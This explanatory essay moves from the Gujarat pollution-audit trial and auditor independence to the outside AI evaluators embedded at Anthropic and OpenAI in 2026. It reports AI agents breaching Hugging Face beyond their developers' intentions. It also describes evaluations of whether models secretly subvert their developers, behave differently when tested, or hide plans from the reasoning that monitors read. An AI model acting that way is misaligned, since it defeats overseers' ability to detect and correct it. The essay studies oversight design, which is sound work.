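The researchers worked with the regulator and took 473 factories in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010 they moved 233 of these, picked at random, to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
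- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors were apparently making up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

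The table covers all the pollutants. The figures for the new system come from adding the paper's estimated effects to the old system's averages.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (false passes) | 28.8% | 5.4% |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false passes. (If auditors sometimes reported a clean reading as dirty, the true shares of false passes would be slightly higher than these differences.)

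In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a factory under the new system. This is close to the overall result, which suggests that the new system did not simply attract better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' pollution again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research centre to which the economists belong, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

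The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. Factories that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure warning or a power cut in under 10% of cases, while those at more than ten times the limit did in over 70%. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty factory than for a slightly dirty one. The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends heavily on a few extremely high readings under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

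### Which change did the work?

Every factory in the new system got all the changes, so the trial can't show what any one of them would have done alone. There were too few factories to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody re-measures, an auditor can take a higher fee and invent the readings as before. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors can win business by being known as lenient, even with some re-measuring. And an auditor assigned at random for too low a fee can't afford to take the samples.

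Reported pollution under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy pay began, but did not jump under the old system. This suggests that the accuracy pay had an effect. But every auditor in the new system got it at once, so something else that changed for them that January could have caused the jump. Auditors had also reported more pollution under the new system from the start of the first year, so the other three changes seem to have had an effect without the accuracy pay.

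There is a weaker hint that the re-measuring helped. When engineers had recently visited an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because it realised that those factories could be re-measured too.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package, in a form the trial had not tested. In January 2015 the regulator began using software to assign auditors at random, for a set fee. By 2019 it had still not introduced on-site re-measuring, and its officials scrutinised the auditors' reports instead, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, a charity, helped to fund the trial.) Under this arrangement an auditor no longer has to please a factory to be hired again, but a factory can still bribe the auditor it gets, and an official who reads an invented figure has no second measurement to compare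 it with.

India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 now assign registered auditors to factories at random, according to a summary on the legal website TaxTMI. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

### Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies

People who defend letting companies pay their own auditors usually appeal to reputation. Investors value an audit only if they trust the auditor, so a firm that signs false accounts risks losing all its clients. This happened to Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in 2001. Andersen had earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Its clients then abandoned it, as Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*,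 notes, and one of the world's five largest accounting firms had all but disappeared by the end of 2002. (A criminal conviction, which the Supreme Court later overturned, contributed to this.)

The penalty was real and about as severe as possible, but the prospect of it had not kept the audits honest. One reason may be that a firm and its partners face different risks. Suppose an honest report would lose a partner $1 million in pay because the client would leave. A false report has a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost each of the firm's 1,000 partners $2 million. The expected cost of the false report is then $100 million for the firm, but only $100,000 for the partner who signs it.

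The credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the safety of each bundle. Scholl writes that if an agency was too strict, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one agency, which found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them. The difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, which suggests that some people at the agency could see the problem. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

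Reputation gives auditors a reason to be accurate only if whoever hires them values accuracy. In Gujarat the factories hired their own auditors, and many of them wanted leniency. Duflo and colleagues did find some evidence that a reputation for accuracy brought higher fees even there, and they expect reputation to matter more in markets with a few large firms. But they also point out that reputation was not enough in American accounting and credit rating, which were such markets.

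After Enron, Congress set up a body to inspect the auditors of public companies. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Assigning auditors at random would go further, but each assignment would have to last several years because an auditor needs time to learn a large company's books. Scholl adds that random assignment would remove the competition that some people hope will improve the methods of AI companies' evaluators.

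### Who audits the auditors?

In the trial, college engineers checked the auditors, but someone could bribe the engineers too. Duflo and colleagues warn that engineers and auditors might have begun to collude in a longer trial. A second team could check the engineers, but that team would need checking too.

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom husbands set to watch their wives. Leonid Hurwicz used the question as the title of his 2007 Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* An endless chain of guardians seems impossible because, as Hurwicz noted, there isn't usually an infinite supply of them.

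Adding levels of auditors takes less work than it seems to if each level checks only a sample. If there are 1,000 audits and each level re-checks a fifth of the work of the level below, the successive levels do 200 checks, then 40, then 8, and the whole chain adds only about 250. But eight checks reveal very little about whether the people who did the 40 are honest, and soon there is nothing left to sample. The chain therefore has to end with a level that nobody checks, whose work has to be taken on trust.

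### Ending with someone trusted

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz agreed that some people can be trusted without one. He called them intervenors: people whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to restrain others. A chain of overseers that ends with an intervenor is sound, but those who build it have to recognise such a person in advance and hope that they don't change. Major Hering's question about launch orders was about a chain that ends with the president.

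Voters can also be the final overseers, since they can remove officials who tolerate corruption. This replaces trust in one person with trust that elections are free and that voters will hear about the corruption, often from the people who were supposed to prevent it.

Hurwicz argued that the people at the top need not be especially virtuous. He described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials organised a sting operation and had the culprits arrested. The operation helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame. The same self-interest could have led them to keep quiet if the scandal had threatened to reach them.

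### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz's other solution was to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so no guard goes unwatched. If watching always detects wrongdoing, guard 1 can steal only if guard 2 keeps quiet, and guard 2 can keep quiet only if guard 3 does too, so a theft requires all three to cooperate.

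Hurwicz himself said the circle works on the condition that watching makes people truthful. That is a lot to assume about people who depend on one another. Guard 3 may hesitate to report guard 2 because guard 1 could retaliate with a bad report on guard 3. All three also gain if they agree to overlook one another's faults, as many of the missile officers at Malmstrom did. An honest guard also needs someone outside the circle who will act on a report.

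### Random re-checks with penalties

Re-checking a sample can deter far more dishonesty than it finds. If a false report earns an auditor a gain g, and the auditor faces a re-check with probability q, which exposes the lie with probability d and leads to a penalty F, lying doesn't pay as long as

q × d × F > g

Suppose a factory offers an auditor 20,000 rupees for a false pass, one in five readings is re-checked, as in Gujarat, and only half of the re-checks expose a lie, because pollution varies from day to day and a small discrepancy doesn't prove one. The auditor then has a one in ten chance of being caught, so the penalty has to exceed 200,000 rupees, which is more than four audit fees, to outweigh the bribe. A fine that large may be hard to collect, but losing the right to work as an auditor could easily cost more.

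This arrangement depends on trusting whoever draws the sample, does the re-checks and imposes the penalty. If the person drawing the sample warns the auditors which readings will be re-checked, the auditors can falsify only the others, for which q is zero.

Economists have looked for ways to rely less on the second inspector. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes monitors answerable for monitoring. As Duflo and colleagues describe it, the person in charge randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. As with the test images in airport screening, whoever made the change knows the right answer but could leak it to the monitor.

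*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) is about the bribery of monitors. In its model, an employer can gain by randomly varying the monitor's incentives and letting only the monitor know what they are. A criminal then doesn't know how large a bribe the monitor will accept, so a low offer may fail, while a high one makes the crime less profitable. Whether random incentives work best depends on what the criminal and the monitor each already know.

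### Letting anyone check

Publishing the results lets anyone act as an auditor. Since 2017 the state of Maharashtra has rated large factories from one to five stars for particulate pollution and posted the ratings online. J-PAL reports that in a pilot, a public rating made a factory more likely to receive a formal legal communication from the regulator. Publication may therefore work partly by embarrassing officials into enforcing the rules.

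But a resident who looks up a factory's star rating can't repeat the test and has to trust the government measurements behind it. Publication works much better when people can check the thing itself, as with a mathematical proof or a program's source code. Even then, the published version must be the real one, which was not true of Grok's published prompts in July 2025. Someone must also check it, and each reader may assume that others have.

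### Measuring instead of judging

Some rules need no guardian once the equipment is in place. Hurwicz gave the example of car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The equivalent for pollution is a sensor in the chimney that sends live readings to the regulator. Sensors like these at factories in Surat made it possible to run a market in permits to emit particulates. In a randomised trial, factories in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. Both groups had sensors, so the reduction was due to the market and not the sensors alone.

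A technician can set a sensor to read low, and a factory may be able to move or block it. So although a sensor can't be bribed, people still have to trust whoever installs, calibrates and repairs it. They also have to trust whoever decided what to measure, since a chimney sensor that detects only particulates will miss a toxic gas.

Gujarat's auditors were checking something unusually easy to measure. Pollution has units and a legal limit, and two honest people with the same equipment should get similar results, so a second measurement could expose a false report. Few disputes about whether an AI system is safe can be settled that way.

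### The arithmetic of layers

Wherever checking stops, something must be taken on trust, so using several kinds of check at once is appealing. If three layers each catch 80% of failures independently, 0.8% of failures (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) escape all three.

Suppose that 5% of failures are invisible to every layer, while each layer still catches 80% of the rest. The share that escapes three layers is 5% + 95% × 0.8%, or about 5.8%. That is about seven times the 0.8% that would escape if no failures were invisible to every layer.

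| Layers | Escape if all failures are visible | Escape if 5% are invisible | Share of arriving failures that the last layer catches, if 5% are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 76% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 35% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 2% |

A fourth layer as good as the others adds almost nothing, because the first three have already removed nearly all the failures it could catch. It cannot detect 87% of the failures that reach it. No number of further layers of this kind can bring the total below 5%.

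The problem won't show up in the inspectors' own records. If there are 1,000 visible failures, the first three layers catch 800, 160 and 32 of them. Adding 53 invisible failures, about 5% of the new total, doesn't change those counts. A manager who sees each layer catch far fewer failures than the one before will probably conclude that the system works, which is true only for the visible failures.

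Gujarat's auditors and engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places. A factory that piped waste into the ground at night, away from the usual outlet, could have passed both inspections even if the inspectors were honest, and it would also have passed a third and fourth inspection of the same kind. A resident who notices that the well water smells might catch only one such factory in five and know nothing about chimneys. In the example above, adding residents' reports would still reduce the failure rate by one percentage point, compared with 0.6 points for a fourth expert layer.

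## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with some of the access that employees have. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff directly, none of which is possible for someone who tests only the finished model.

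The company being checked picks its own evaluators, as in Gujarat before the reform, and negotiates what they may see and publish. These terms vary widely, even for the same evaluator at different companies.

### Promises and negotiations

The promises followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents acted in ways their developers had not intended. In the best known, in July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the pace at which they make models more capable. As a first step, he promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test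 if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

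The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. This difficulty is real because details of how a company trained a model may be both valuable to a competitor and the evidence for a finding about risk.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) employee-like access. METR is a Californian nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

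Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits to the six evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter, after internal approval. The six are also walled off from the rest of their own organisation, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they are doing.

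Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This makes an unreasonable redaction embarrassing for Anthropic, but if the two disagree, outsiders still have to decide whom to believe. METR has already reviewed redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, where it saw the unredacted text and assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were good (METR, 2026).

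METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Later in the year, METR questioned the methods of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. These criticisms are modest evidence of independence, since METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its work. However, they concerned Anthropic's own risk reports, and an embedded team can also look for problems that those reports leave out.

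### Accenture and SecureBio

METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and freedom to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with narrower access and publication rights. It also told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they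 learn how its models work.

This is arguably a reasonable way to start, because an inexperienced evaluator might misread a test and publish a false alarm or a false reassurance. But a company that can approve reports can also suppress accurate ones. Evaluators who hope to move up a level also have a reason not to annoy the company, since it decides on promotions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of the announcement, in which OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. Each organisation has its own assignment:

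- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It also intends to assess the systems that monitor models.
- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.
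- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's assignment is to check four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If training did accidentally reward subversion, the tests might still reveal it, and if they didn't, the monitors might. But the tests and monitors can fail together. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A model that can recognise a test may also be better at keeping its plans out of the reasoning that monitors read.

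METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that experiments on unreleased models would ideally come with the same access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have.

The table compares four of the arrangements.

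| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who pays | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | METR says it takes no money from AI companies |
| What the evaluator can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with a few exceptions | Less than METR | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Checkpoints and records from one training run |
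| Whom the evaluator can speak to | Employees generally | Employees, with details unsettled in September | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Depends on the access agreed with OpenAI |
| Who can block publication | Nobody, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic, which approves new evaluators' reports | Nobody outright, but OpenAI can redact confidential information | Nobody outright, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |

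All four arrangements give the evaluators influence mainly through what they publish. Unlike a launch officer, who can refuse to turn a key if he or she doubts an order, an embedded evaluator who thinks a model may be unsafe can only say so and hope that the company or the public responds.

### Talking to employees

The two companies differ most clearly in how freely evaluators can talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can suggest people to add to the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety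 program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

A short list of approved people can easily leave out those who know about a problem. If five of a company's 400 researchers know about it and the company approves 20 researchers at random, there is only about a 23% chance that the list includes any of the five. In practice a company will mostly approve people who work on the subject, which improves the odds. But a manager who wants to hide the problem can leave all five off the list.

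Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and mistaken rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether inconvenient evidence is published. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, which is a useful safeguard if readers notice it.

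Employees may be reluctant to speak even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

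Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators, since people who aren't sure what they may say tend to say less. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak" and worried that the company would search their personal phones. A company could reduce the problem by publishing exactly what employees may tell an evaluator and letting them speak to evaluators in private. The day before Anthropic announced its access, METR proposed private interviews with staff.

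Korbak and others argue that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge, which Korbak called an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

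The lack of standards explains why terms differ between companies, but Altman had already given his own standard. The programme seems to fall short of it, because employees can normally discuss work with more than a set of approved colleagues and can read the company's messages. Mowshowitz largely agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the weaker White House accord.

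### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic calls the work urgent and says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership in which the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms use Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. Accenture will therefore assess a product it also helps to sell. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it. Accenture has many other clients and may not depend much on Anthropic's business, but the managers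 who run the joint group probably do.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, organised the letter. The signatories wrote that, at a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, unless its business with Anthropic isn't significant.

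METR passes all three and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics have still questioned its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument about the Forum's members. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of another evaluator, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if evaluators of oil companies had similar connections to those companies.

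None of the letter's three minimum conditions concerns an evaluator's donors or its staff's previous jobs. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, by Koivula and Tlaie (2025), describes two further risks: an evaluator who used to work for an AI company may still hold shares in it that are hard to sell, and one who hopes to work there later may be reluctant to offend it. An AI company may also want to buy an evaluator. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

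None of this shows that anyone has slanted a finding, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against a simple version of that charge. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked at an AI company. Honest error may be a more serious problem than slanted findings, because people with the same training, funders and friends are likely to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Four evaluators from this circle may therefore amount to fewer than four independent checks.

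### Four assessors, mostly one check each

OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different things, so they divide the work more than they add redundancy. METR and Apollo will both examine monitoring and may catch each other's mistakes there. But if Transluce overlooks a gap in the alignment tests, the others may never look at those tests closely enough to notice.

METR also works at both companies. An evaluator that has seen how both work can notice when one is unusually careless, but a mistake in METR's methods could now affect two leading developers at once. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

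One proposal in the negotiations would bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and might force the companies to use a wider range of evaluators. It could also leave a company with a weak evaluator, because so few organisations are qualified.

Even unrelated evaluators would have to rely on the same young science of AI evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of models working together. An outsider who repeats a company's tests and gets the same results has confirmed that the company reported them honestly, but the model may still be unsafe.

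### Six days on site

METR's review of the Hugging Face incident shows how little a small team can read for itself. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit did the review. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgment and reliability. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

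METR reported in August that the agents involved had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading for six eight-hour days would have about seven seconds for each, so the reviewers had little choice but to delegate. They were open about delegating, which lets readers judge how much to rely on the result.

An AI reader can make systematic errors as well as random ones. It may share the blind spots of the agents whose records it summarises, and it could too readily accept their explanations of what they were doing.

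Reviewers can measure part of this problem by checking a random sample of the summaries against the original records. If they check 60 and find no serious mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the summaries contain one. But a 1% error rate across 70,000 records would still mean 700 mistakes, and one of them might affect the most important message.

Embedded evaluators have much more time. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days between them over four months, compared with 18 in the Hugging Face review. They can also learn how the company's systems work and ask follow-up questions. But they have more to examine, since a large training run keeps producing records while they read, and OpenAI can pay far more people to build models than any nonprofit can to check them.

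### What state law adds

The companies entered into all of these arrangements voluntarily and could end or narrow them. The accord they signed at the White House is also voluntary. State law could make outside checks compulsory, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

California's legislators have considered two other approaches. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A state expert group was due to report in November 2026.

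When audits are compulsory, a company can't stop being audited because it dislikes the findings. But Gujarat's unreliable audits were compulsory too, so the effect of an audit law depends heavily on who assigns the auditors and whether anyone re-checks their work. Protection from lawsuits, as in SB 813, could make audits less reliable, because a company has more to gain from finding a lenient certifier if the certificate limits its liability.

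Anthropic defends embedded evaluators by comparing them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank did not choose and that can order the bank to change its practices. An audit law could give AI evaluators similar backing, especially if a public body received their unredacted reports. Trade secrets would then be a weaker reason for withholding evidence, because the company could show the evidence to that body without publishing it.

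Courts can already obtain some evidence that evaluators can't, because they can order a company to produce documents and its employees to testify under oath. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and can take years.

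Federal law may also override state AI laws. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced much of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the federal bill it was based on, and not clearly better than passing no bill.
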